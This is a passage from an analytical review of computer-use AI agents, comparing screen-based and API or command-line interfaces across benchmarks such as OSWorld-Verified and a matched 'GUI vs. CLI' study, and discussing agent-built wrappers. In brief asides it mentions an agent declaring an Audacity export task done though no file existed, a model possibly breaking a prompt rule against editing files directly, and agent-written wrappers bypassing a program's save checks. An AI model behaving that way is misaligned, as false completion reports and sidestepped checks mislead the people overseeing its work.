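A faster connection, on the other hand, slowed Astra down. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to at most 28 milliseconds, and the average task time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99. Astra now saw the screen before the program had reacted. In one case it opened the Save As dialog, saw no dialog in the screenshot, and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. They attribute the slowdown to training, since models have not practised at different speeds. So even a very strong agent had habits that depended on the timing of its usual interface, as one would expect on the first view.

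### The record on OSWorld-Verified

The best-known evidence for this view comes from scores on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 mostly short tasks. The table tracks the best result Yutori lists for a single model working only through the screen.

| Date of result | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
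| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Humans scored 72.4% on the original 2024 benchmark. The models now score much higher, though the comparison is approximate because the benchmark has since been corrected.

Developers report similar figures. R&D World (2026) collected results from Anthropic's documents, including 85.0% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Bai and colleagues report 86.2% for Qwen-CUA and 87.6% for a larger version, which is higher than any single model's score in the table. Astra's 91.6% in the speed tests is not comparable because it includes partial credit and covers only 50 tasks.

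OpenAI calls Astra "the world's best computer use model" but gives no OSWorld-Verified score for it. The company supports the claim with ScreenSpot-Pro and a partial score of 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Its table has no result on either test for Claude Fable 5.1, Astra's closest rival, so it does not show that Astra is better. Furze (2026) nevertheless concluded in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, based on his own work with Fable 5.1 and Astra, that computer use has "for the most part, been solved". Two months earlier, Steelman Labs had called it far from solved.

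Both judgements depend on the tasks considered. The larger Qwen-CUA model scores 87.6% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completes only 21.2% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

Marking errors may also account for some of the remaining failures at scores this high. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. At that rate, about two of the 14 points that Fable 5 lost would be due to marking errors. Qian did not audit the passes, some of which may also be wrong. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking were more common than misplaced clicks. But in *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) found that click errors were still among the characteristic failures of some models. Dong scored agents on the subgoals within each task, and Claude Opus 5 reached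 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### Predictions and limits

If this view is right, the interface gap should shrink with each generation of models. Aggarwal and Welleck cite two studies in support. In *Programming with Pixels*, the gap narrowed across Claude generations, and in *ApprenticeBench*, the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs.

The leaderboard is less clear. In early August 2025, the best entry that could run code as a separate action scored 60.8%, and the best without that option scored 56.0%. A year later, the figures in Yutori's list were 90.2% and 86.0%, so the lead had hardly changed. The comparison is weak evidence either way because the systems and their models differ. The gap between models in elaborate harnesses and models on their own did close. In 2025, the 56.0% came from a model in an elaborate harness, and the best model on its own scored 43.9%.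 The 86.0% a year later came from a model on its own.

The view also implies that an agent's skill should carry over to software it never trained on, but so far this has happened only partly. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model, with two billion parameters, on a quarter or a half of the 200 programs in Gym-Anything. On the programs left out of training, it made only 22 to 27% of the gain expected from training on all 200, compared with 65 to 87% on the programs it had practised. Larger models may generalise better, but the larger of the two models that Wang and colleagues trained, with 397 billion parameters, shows a similar pattern. It improved by 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the same kinds of desktop program as its training, but by only 2.0 points on WebArena, whose websites were new to it. More varied practice helped, as increasing the number of environments from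 10 to 80 brought gains that more data alone did not.

Much of the progress in this account came from training on screens rather than from general capability. Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7 scored 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified, while Qwen-CUA, which was trained specifically to use screens, scored 86.2%. Someone who thinks competence depends on the interface could accept all three phases and reply that agents became good at using screens because developers trained them to. The remaining disagreement is about interfaces that agents weren't trained on.

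Aggarwal and Welleck, who support the view, say efficiency "may differ" between interfaces even when success rates do not. Bai and colleagues, also supporters, write more strongly, "Generality, however, does not imply optimality." They also found that an internal browser version of Qwen-CUA exposed weaknesses that benchmarks had missed, including trouble with unfamiliar layouts and recovering from failed actions.

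Bai and colleagues found that adding a command line to Qwen-CUA lowered its score on MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal computer tasks, from 58.7 to 55.1, even though the average number of turns per task fell from 63.6 to 49.1. They think the model had not yet learned when to switch between the command line and the screen. They still expect future agents to use code or structured tools where these exist, with the screen as the "universal grounding and fallback layer" for everything else.

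## The view that software should be given interfaces for agents

If agents work better with structured tools wherever these exist, people could build more such tools. Supporters of this view regard training agents to use screens as an expensive way to cope with programs designed for humans. They would rather change the program, or add a layer on top of it, so that an agent can call `update_supplier` instead of looking for a text field.

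### The case for changing the software

Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, proposes a principle of parity, under which an agent should be able to do through a callable interface whatever a person can do through a program's GUI. The precedent is accessibility for people with disabilities. Developers accommodated blind users by adding labels, roles and keyboard routes to the programs everyone else used, rather than by writing separate ones.

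Part of the argument is cost, which was far lower through the API in Reflex's test. Peng is at least as concerned with control. An agent that clicks through an accounting program using a clerk's login can usually do anything that login allows. With an API, the owner can issue a key that lets the agent edit suppliers' addresses but not their bank details.

A good interface also helps weaker models. Peng gave agents the APIs of ten open-source programs, with documentation but no screen. On 58 tasks that the APIs covered, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 56, and Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model running on a local machine, completed 45. When the documentation listed only the APIs' addresses, Opus completed 50. Peng did not run the same tasks on a screen, so the test shows that APIs are enough for such tasks but not whether they work better than a screen.

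Comparing old and new releases of the same software provides stronger evidence that interface design matters. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two models the same 255 tasks in four releases of six desktop programs, using the functions that each release offers to programmers. In every program, both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. With the oldest release, the agent had to work out eleven bands and build them one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. The newest release has an operation that needs only the band width, and the agent finished in 11 turns. The models may also have learned more about some releases than others in training, which could explain part of the difference.

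Most well-known software already has part of such an interface. Peng listed 1,299 things that people can do in 30 products and judged that programs could fully do 71.5% of them through official interfaces. GitHub scored highest overall, while the video editor CapCut offered almost nothing. Where some API existed, only 11.7% of capabilities came with the full set of safeguards, including confirmation by a person and an audit trail. Even products with good APIs would need further work to provide the control that Peng wants.

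Agents also need a standard way to find out which functions a program offers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for this. A program's owner, or anyone who can connect to it, runs an MCP server. The agent's harness sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. To use a tool, the harness sends `tools/call` with the name and the inputs. This lets a developer write one server for an accounting program instead of a separate connection for every agent. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers' kits for MCP are now downloaded more than 400 million times a month. But MCP only describes functions and carries calls to them, so someone still has to write the function that changes the address.

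### Building functions from inside a program

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, have a coding agent write a command-line interface for an existing program. The agent first looks beneath the GUI for the engine that does the work, the format of the saved files, and any existing scripting functions or commands. It then writes commands named after the things users work with, such as layers or slides, and tests that run these commands against the real program.

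For the 3D program Blender, CLI-Anything produces 53 public commands. The command `object add cube` adds a cube to a text file that describes the scene, without using Blender itself. The agent can read this file back or undo the change. When the agent asks for a picture, CLI-Anything converts the file into a script, runs the script in Blender without opening a window, and checks that an image has appeared. The check is necessary because a program can exit without an error and leave no output.

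Yang and colleagues argue that if a script can check a finished file, as in many computer-use benchmarks, a script can often build the file too. They report how often agents use their catalogue of 65 entries, but they give no success rates. Wu and colleagues, who were developing a rival system, tested CLI-Anything on 368 tasks in eight programs. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 17.4% of the tasks with the generated commands and 68.5% by writing code that called the programs' own functions. The gap arose mainly because the generated commands left out things the tasks required.

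In *AXIS*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents build functions by using a program, in this case Microsoft Word. One agent worked through tasks from Word's help pages and others it made up. Other agents turned useful sequences of its actions into functions. For example, the first version of the function for highlighting text selected the text, then clicked the Home tab and the highlighter. Another agent then searched Word's documentation for a way to avoid the clicks and replaced them with one line of code that sets the highlight colour. The system then tested each function on randomly generated documents and kept the functions that worked.

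AXIS started with six basic actions and ended with 73 functions. On 50 tasks from wikiHow and Microsoft's website, an agent with these functions completed 84%, compared with 52% for an agent that worked mainly through the GUI. It also took half as long. Both agents used GPT-4o, which was poor at finding things on a screen, so the gain would probably be smaller with a current model. In a separate study, 20 people did five tasks by hand and then had each agent do them. On the harder tasks, AXIS had a 95% success rate and took 57 seconds on average. People working by hand had a 97.5% success rate but took 168 seconds, and the GUI agent had a 45% success rate.

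AXIS needs a program with a basic API, operating manuals and, for now, a way to call the API from Python. Word meets all three conditions and is unusually well documented.

### Using what programs already send out

Modern web pages often fetch their data separately from their layout. When someone opens a product page, the page's code calls an address on the site's server and receives the price as structured data. These addresses work much like an API, except that the site's owner has not documented them and may change them at any time. GPT-5.5 found one on its own when it booked the hotel suite in Steelman Labs' example.

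*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that saves the network calls one agent discovers so that other agents can use them. While an agent browses, Unbrowse records the network traffic, discards advertising and analytics, and works out what inputs each remaining call takes and what it returns. It publishes these descriptions in a shared index but keeps passwords on the agent's own machine. The next agent that needs the same information can make the call without opening a browser.

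On 94 websites, these calls took 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 seconds for a browser. All the sites were already in the index, and the tasks only involved looking things up. The browser was running a fixed script, not an AI agent, so the test measured speed, not whether agents succeed more often. On 20 sites that were new to the index, finding and publishing a call took 12.4 seconds on average and failed twice. Tham and colleagues estimate that a popular call makes up for this time after three to five uses. Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse, which charges for searches of the index.

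Desktop programs also expose useful information through their accessibility trees. In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) built an MCP server that uses this information without changing the programs. Suppose an agent needs to send a message. If the accessibility tree lists an enabled Send button with a "press" action, Tactile triggers the action directly, so it doesn't have to click the right spot on the screen. If the button is not in the tree, Tactile uses text recognition to find the word "Send" on the screen and clicks its centre. For a video timeline or a drawing, where neither method works, the agent has to work from the picture. After each action that changes something, Tactile reads the screen again to check the result.

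On a set of Mac tasks, OpenAI's Codex completed 50.0% with Tactile and 41.1% without it. The gain was about ten points on tasks with good accessibility data and under six on the rest. Liu and colleagues also tested four agents on 96 tasks and report gains of 2 to 11 points, but the scoring inflates these figures. For each task they took the best result from three settings, including the agent without Tactile. Tactile could therefore never lower the score, and an agent had up to three chances at a task instead of one.

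### Programs with little to build on

All four methods depend on something that the program or website already provides. So does *CUA-Universe* (2026), which offers agents about 404 commands for 16 applications, built from scripting functions, saved files or existing command lines. An old or neglected program may have none of these.

Missing source code is often the easiest gap to get around. Microsoft does not publish Word's code, but AXIS could work through its API. Yang and colleagues also describe commands for a commercial card game, Slay the Spire II, which has no ready-made interface for other programs. An add-on inside the game reads the player's cards and the enemies' intentions and presses the game's internal buttons, giving agents 24 actions, such as `play-card` and `end-turn`. This is possible only because the game allows added code to run. A 1990s accounting package that exists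 only as a compiled file, and keeps its records in a closed format, may give other programs no way to connect to it. Yang and colleagues accept that agents will still need accessibility data or screen control for some programs of this kind.

Without accessibility data, Tactile has only text recognition and vision, which a good screen agent already has. Liu and colleagues list remote desktops among the cases that need vision. Doing better there would require installing Tactile, or a wrapper, on the server where the program runs. Physical equipment can present the same problem. *PUDA* (2026) lets agents run laboratory equipment from a command line, but presumably only if a computer can already control it.

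A method that would otherwise work can fail because a site's owner has not permitted it. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that calling a site's internal addresses without its agreement is a legal "grey area", and Unbrowse does not yet check the file that lists what automated visitors should avoid. The typical speed-up was 2.1 times on heavily protected sites, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected ones. Tham and colleagues did not test sites that block everything except browsers, where the method would fail completely. Owners can also refuse screen agents, but an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor is harder to block.

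The case for changing software is therefore strongest when its developers are still active and willing to help, and weakest for abandoned programs, even though those often need a new interface most.

### When the agent writes the wrapper

Wrappers used to need a programmer, which made them too expensive for many old programs, but agents can now write them. The coding agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) makes small tools for itself during a task, such as a search command suited to the code it is working on. In *ZhuLong* (2026), an agent experiments with a chip-design program's functions before starting the main work and adds what it learns to the program's incomplete documentation.

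Wu and colleagues' system, ANIS, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to build a wrapper for a whole program. It queries the running program for its functions and writes a command for each. It then runs each command, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a setting with one that reads the setting back. The process took 17 to 36 hours per program.

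With these commands, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 72.3% of the 368 tasks, compared with 68.5% through the programs' own functions, and used about a quarter as many tokens. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the commands that read settings back, its success rate fell to 60.3%. In the engineering design program FreeCAD, success fell from 96.8% to 77.4% with the wrapper, partly because some commands were missing. ANIS also combined steps that agents often repeated into larger commands, which raised the overall rate to 74.5%, but it had derived these commands from attempts at the same tasks. In a separate trial on 110 tasks it had not used to derive them, the larger commands added only three successes.

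A wrapper of this kind changes the actions available to an agent. The add-on for Slay the Spire II, for example, lets an agent play a card with a single command, which it could previously do only by moving the mouse. If an agent can make such changes itself, this view becomes harder to distinguish from the view that general capability can be trusted. Supporters of that view can say that a strong enough model will build whatever interface it lacks, while those who want better interfaces can reply that a model would build one only if it helped.

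Whether a wrapper is worth building depends partly on cost. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.4% of the same 368 tasks through the programs' own functions, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Flash completed with the full ANIS wrapper. A better model therefore helped at least as much as a better interface. But once a strong model has built the wrapper, a cheaper one can use it for every later task. ANIS saved DeepSeek V4 Flash about 63,000 tokens per task, or 63 million over a thousand tasks, and took Opus 4.8 a day or so to build. The savings could justify that work for a popular program, but perhaps not for one that a single office uses twice a month.

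An agent that has only a picture of the screen can still write a kind of wrapper by saving a sequence of clicks as a function, as AXIS did before it found the API calls. The model then does not have to work out each click again, but the program's state is no easier to read, so the function may still fail without anyone noticing.

Agent-written wrappers may also lack the control that Peng wants from official APIs, which let the owner decide what agents may do. An agent that worked out the accounting program's file format could write a new address straight into the records, which might bypass the checks the program makes when a clerk presses Save. It could change bank details just as easily. The only limits would be those the agent chose to build into the wrapper and any imposed by the operating system or file permissions.

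## Does the same model do worse without an API?

The most direct way to test these three views is to give one model the same task twice, once through functions or commands and once through a screen. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2024, with conflicting results. In the earliest, agents did about twice as well with an API as with a browser. In the most closely matched comparison, from June 2026, three strong models did far worse with typed commands than with the screen.

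### Websites with and without their APIs

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. The first agent browsed by reading each page's accessibility tree and then clicking or typing, and it completed 14.8% of the tasks. The second only wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs, and it completed 29.2%. The third could choose either method at each step, and it completed 38.9%.

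One task was to count the commits (saved changes) that a user called SaptakS had made to a project on GitLab, a site for storing code. The browsing agent scrolled through other people's commits until it ran out of steps, then answered that SaptakS had made none. The API agent fetched the list and counted the matching entries in three lines of code. Python helped too, because it let the agent filter a long list without reading it. The interface gap of 14.4 points therefore measures the combined value of an API and a programming language.

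Song and colleagues also improved the APIs in ways an ordinary user could not have. Where a site's functions lacked documentation, they went through the site's code and had GPT-4o write the documentation from it. They had to create new functions for the forum, a simplified copy of Reddit whose API could not search for posts. The API agent still did better on GitLab, which offers 988 well-documented functions, than on the forum.

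The agent with both methods did better than either of the others. If the browsing agent and the API agent had failed on unrelated tasks, at least one of them would have succeeded on

1 − (1 − 0.148)(1 − 0.292) ≈ 0.40

of the tasks, and the combined agent came close to that. In practice a task that is hard one way tends to be hard the other way too, so the combined agent probably finished some tasks by switching partway. The shopping site's API, for instance, covered most ordinary tasks but could not add an item to a wish list, which left the browser. *Learn from Move* (2026) lists two later projects, CoAct-1 and OSWorld-MCP, that also found gains from combining screen actions with programmatic tools. The gains are not automatic, as Qwen-CUA's lower score with a command line showed.

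The size of the gap in 2024 is weak evidence of its size for current models. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored 51.2% on WebArena in a general-purpose browser harness, far above the 2024 API agent. A better model working with the same websites could therefore have avoided many of the old browsing agent's failures.

### Tools inside a code editor

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *Programming with Pixels*, made a similar comparison for programming, where agents usually have exact text and direct commands. They showed agents the screen of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, and had them act by typing, pointing and clicking. The benchmark covers 15 kinds of task, from fixing reported bugs to designing user interfaces. General computer-use agents often came close to specialised coding agents and sometimes beat them, although Claude was the only model tested that performed well. Agents improved significantly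 when they could call the editor's tools directly instead of using them through the screen.

The tools were already in the editor, so missing actions cannot explain that improvement. The agents had trouble with grounding, the skill of locating where to click. They also neglected tools that would have made some tasks trivial, perhaps because they didn't know the tools were there. A list of callable functions solves both problems, since the agent can see which tools are available and no longer has to click on them. Giving agents the same list but still making them click would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing about the tools and how much from not having to click.

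The same ambiguity affects the later finding that the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. Newer models may have become better at clicking, or they may have learned more about what code editors contain.

### When commands are the poorer interface

"GUI vs. CLI", the matched study of 440 desktop tasks by Zhou and colleagues, controlled for more than either of these comparisons because it also restricted how agents on each side could act. Command-line agents could look around with an ordinary shell, but they had to make every change through command sets from CLI-Anything and had to declare a task infeasible if those commands weren't sufficient. Screen agents could not open a terminal or a scripting console.

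These rules make the comparison cleaner, but they make the command line much less useful than usual. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell would write a script to edit the file.

| Model | Screen | Commands | Interface gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | −34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | −31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | unknown |

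Zhou and colleagues mainly compare the best screen agent, which scored 59.1%, with the best command agent, which scored 48.2%. This understates the difference because the command score came from GPT-5.5, a newer model that they did not test on the screen. The three models they tested both ways scored 24 to 35 points lower with commands than on the screen.

Those three models also scored within a point of each other through commands, but GPT-5.5 scored twice as high with the same commands. The three models' failures were therefore not good evidence that the interface made success impossible. Half of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 came from the LibreOffice programs, where it completed 25 of 39 word-processor tasks, against 2 for GPT-5.4, and 17 of 36 spreadsheet tasks, against none. GPT-5.5 may have combined the commands better or given up less readily. It may also have broken the rule against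 editing files directly, since Zhou and colleagues imposed that rule through the prompt.

An agent can do worse with commands than with a screen because a command set contains only what its author thought to include. In one task, the agent had to change the default sample format in the audio editor Audacity to 32-bit float, which on the screen means choosing from a list in the preferences window. The commands did not cover Audacity's preferences, so the agent guessed from what it could see that the setting was called `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`. Audacity stores it as `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`, with the value 524293, and that line of the settings file did not change. In another task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD design. The command crashed because it read the FreeCAD file as if it were in CLI-Anything's own format, and the agent declared the task infeasible.

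A mature GUI rarely has gaps like these, because most of a program's users have no other way to work. It also supplies defaults that a command-line agent must work out for itself. When a user adds a sphere in FreeCAD's GUI, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the user can then give it any label. An agent working through commands labeled a sphere "Planet", as instructed, but also made "Planet" its internal name. The agent failed the checks on the sphere because they looked for an object named "Sphere".

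Few users would have minded, but the case suggests a bias in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues took most of their tasks from a collection with step-by-step instructions for using the GUI. They rewrote the instructions, removed tasks that suited only one interface and added others to restore the balance, but at least one check still depended on the GUI's default behavior.

Command-line agents did better than screen agents on work made up of many small, exact pieces. One task asked for a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent completed it, while the screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram undrawn. The results therefore vary by program. The last column gives GPT-5.5's results after Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands.

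| Programs | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Audacity, MuseScore | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| LibreOffice Calc | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| FreeCAD, CloudCompare | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Obsidian, Zotero | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
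| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Much of the deficit probably comes from these particular commands rather than from programmatic interfaces in general. In tests by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash did far better with programs' own functions than with CLI-Anything. Their comparison of software releases, which checked the finished file the same way for every release, also suggests this. Claude Haiku 4.5's gain in QGIS was about as large as GPT-5.4's loss from working without the screen. An interface gap is therefore specific to the API and GUI being compared, and a better API could reverse it.

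### Repairing the commands

To measure how much of the shortfall came from missing commands, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex, read the code of the final checks. For each check, GPT-5.5 identified the file or setting it inspects and determined whether the existing commands could reliably produce the right result. Where they could not, GPT-5.5 wrote or repaired commands, tested them against the checks and updated the documentation. People approved each stage. GPT-5.5 completed 305 of the 440 tasks with the new and repaired commands, up from 212.

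This is an unfair comparison between commands and the screen. The command-line agent received tools designed around the checks it was about to face, and the screen agent got no comparable help. The agents also ran on different models, since the 59.1% on the screen came from GPT-5.4 and the command-line result came from GPT-5.5. *Learn from Move* nevertheless summarises the result as a repair that "enables CLI agents to outperform their GUI counterparts". The study did not test GPT-5.5 on the screen, where a model that strong might have scored well above 59.1%.

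The repair is more useful for diagnosing the failures with commands, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. The agent still had to choose the right commands and put them in order, but it completed 93 more tasks, so missing or broken commands were a major cause of failure. Some of the gain may have come from the new documentation included in the repair rather than from the commands themselves.

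However, the repair helped less than the study's analysis of failures suggests. Zhou and colleagues blamed the commands for 93.8% of sampled failures. If the commands had been the only problem in those cases, the repair should have removed nearly all of GPT-5.5's 228 failures, but it removed about two fifths. Some tasks probably had a further obstacle that appeared only once the right command existed, and some repaired commands may have caused new failures. A label such as "missing command" identifies something that was wrong with an attempt, but fixing it may not be enough for the attempt to succeed.

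After the repair, the commands could satisfy every check, but GPT-5.5 still failed 135 tasks. In Chrome, it completed 6 of 17 tasks both before and after the repair, while GPT-5.4 completed 15 using the screen. In the LibreOffice spreadsheet program, it went from 17 completed tasks to 15, a difference small enough to be chance. The necessary actions existed, so the agent must have failed to find, choose or combine them.

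A fairer test would repair the commands using one set of tasks, then measure the same model's success on another set, both with the commands and on the screen. Without that, nobody knows how many of the 93 extra successes would carry over to tasks the repairer had not seen.

The repair did cut the agent's average time per task from 188 seconds to 163. Before the repair, GPT-5.4 took 254 seconds with commands and 456 using the screen, but this comparison overstates the speed advantage of commands, because an agent that declares a task infeasible can stop early.

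### Telling the agent where to click

Zhou and colleagues also tried to help the screen agent by giving GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 tasks that depend on following a program's menus and dialogs. The original version of one task was to create three mono tracks in Audacity named Drums, Bass and Synth. In the new version, they also told the agent to choose Tracks > Add New > Mono Track, click the arrow beside the default name to rename each track, and save with Ctrl+S.

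Average time fell by about a fifth, from 397 seconds to 315, but the strict score rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task out of 176. The partial score, which is the average share of checks passed, rose from 74.0% to 75.8%.

So not knowing the procedure was rarely the reason GPT-5.4 failed in these programs. Most of the failures must have come from carrying out the steps or from things the directions did not mention. In one Audacity task outside this experiment, the agent made three labels at exactly the right times and opened the dialog to export them, then declared the task done although no exported file existed. A function that returned an error might have caught this, and so might an agent that looked for the file.

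Reflex's screen agent, by contrast, completed its office task only with a walkthrough. The most likely reason for the difference is that Audacity and LibreOffice have been around for years, so a model's training data will include many tutorials about them, but it may include nothing about the admin panel in Reflex's test. The extra directions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may have mostly repeated what GPT-5.4 had already learned in training.

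### Closer results and different harnesses

More recent evidence shows a smaller gap between GUIs and APIs. In ApprenticeBench, a benchmark NeoCognition published on its blog in 2026 and cited by Aggarwal and Welleck, the strongest agents did at least as well with GUIs as with APIs. This finding covers only those agents, and the quality of the APIs matters as much here as it did for Zhou and colleagues. In Aggarwal and Welleck's own tests, where buttons and functions triggered the same operations, scores differed by at most four points. Large gaps in either direction may therefore depend less on whether an agent clicks buttons or calls functions than on what each interface allows it to do.

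The harness is harder to hold fixed. In "GUI vs. CLI", the command-line agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding products, while the screen agents worked from a plain sequence of screenshots and actions. If the harness made a difference, it probably favoured the command-line agents, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that are new to the agent, are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The company says the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. It does not name the settings or give Astra's score without the changes, so readers cannot tell how much of the 92-point lead over Sol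 is due to the harness. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, described Astra as "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", which suggests that the model accounts for a good part of the lead.

OpenAI's speed figures have a similar problem. The company says that Astra completes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also updated the Codex harness to make computer use faster. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the old model in the new harness or the new model in the old one.

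### Practice or difficulty

The repaired commands and added directions help to distinguish failures caused by missing actions or information from failures caused by lack of skill. They cannot show whether an agent failed because it had too little practice or because the interface would be hard for any agent. All of the models in these comparisons had practised with both screens and programmatic tools, but their developers have not disclosed the proportions.

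The negative gaps in "GUI vs. CLI" count against one simple version of the training explanation, that practice with documented functions and shells makes agents generally better with text than with screens. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models did much better on the screen than with commands. But the screens belonged to well-known programs such as GIMP and LibreOffice, while CLI-Anything's commands were recent and the models had probably never used them. Familiarity could explain the result just as well as missing commands do, and both may have contributed.

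GPT-5.5's higher score with the unrepaired commands does not show whether practice or the interface matters more either, because OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models. The best experiment would train one copy of a model mainly on screens and another mainly on functions, then test both copies on each interface. If each copy did better on the interface it was trained on, practice would be the main cause. If both did worse on screens, screens would be harder to use regardless of practice. A cheaper test would use programs that are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training, so that neither the menus nor the commands are familiar.

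## Does training carry over to old, unfamiliar or specialist software?

Researchers have to vary agents' practice with an interface to find out whether too little practice is why they fail with it. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites (an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop), gave each six designs from different eras of the web, and trained copies of the same small models on some designs and not others.

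### The same websites in six designs

Designs 1 and 2 imitate the early web, with long articles that have no table of contents and, on some pages, a search box at the bottom. Designs 3 and 4 have the tidier navigation bars that came later. Design 5 resembles a modern commercial site, with icons in place of some labelled buttons and pop-up advertisements in the shop. Design 6 is mostly plain and minimal. All six have the same articles, products and 231 goals, such as combining facts from several articles or ordering a product with particular features, which makes 1,386 tasks in total. People completed 97.1% of the tasks they tried.

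The table gives results for Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small Alibaba model that reads text and images, before any extra training. In the "numbered screenshot" condition, each element on the screen has a number drawn over it.

| Design | Page code (HTML) | Accessibility tree | Numbered screenshot | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 27.8% | 20.7% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
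| 3 | 22.6% | 24.6% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 (modern) | 20.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 (minimal) | 27.2% | 23.9% | 21.0% | 0.3% |

The oldest design was the easiest when the model read the page's code and the hardest when it looked at numbered screenshots. Ishmam and Marino think this is because the pages' appearance changed much more than their code. Position may matter too, since a search box at the bottom of a long page is in the code from the start but doesn't appear in a screenshot of the top of the page.

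This pattern is less general than the table suggests. Scores for another small model, Google's Gemma-3 12B, varied across designs by about seven points with either numbered screenshots or page code. Little can be learned from the plain-screenshot results, because Qwen-3 VL could hardly use plain screenshots in any design. Stronger models can work from them, as their scores on OSWorld-Verified show, so these success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would do. Still, the comparison suggests that the advantage of an old page's simpler code could disappear if the agent sees the page only through a remote desktop.

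### Training on one design or several

Small models can learn web tasks by imitating a stronger "teacher" agent. Demonstrations don't carry over between designs of a site, because a click that opens the search page in one may do nothing in another, and recording new ones by hand for each design would be slow. Ishmam and Marino had people refine a written plan for each task while using a single design. Each plan listed what to find, and in what order, in terms that applied to any design. The teacher then carried out the plans in all six designs, and 757 of its 768 attempts succeeded. The small models learned to reproduce the teacher's actions, reasoning, plans and notes from those attempts.

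The next table shows what this did to Qwen-3 4B, a text model that read the accessibility tree.

| Trained on | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

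The copies trained on designs 1 and 5 each did better on the design they were trained on, which suggests that practice was the cause. The score of the copy trained on design 1 also fell steadily as the designs became more modern and less like design 1.

Training on one design also made the model worse elsewhere than it had been with no extra training. After practice on design 1, its score there rose by one point, but its success rate on design 5 fell by about half. An agent can evidently lose general skill by learning one interface too closely.

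Two other models complicate this. Llama-3.1 8B, which could do almost nothing before training, improved on every design after training on design 1 alone. A version of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before acting fell from 29.1% to 14.6% on design 1 after training on that same design, so an unfamiliar layout can't explain the drop. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's way of reasoning may not have suited the model. Some of the declines elsewhere may therefore also come from the training method rather than the design.

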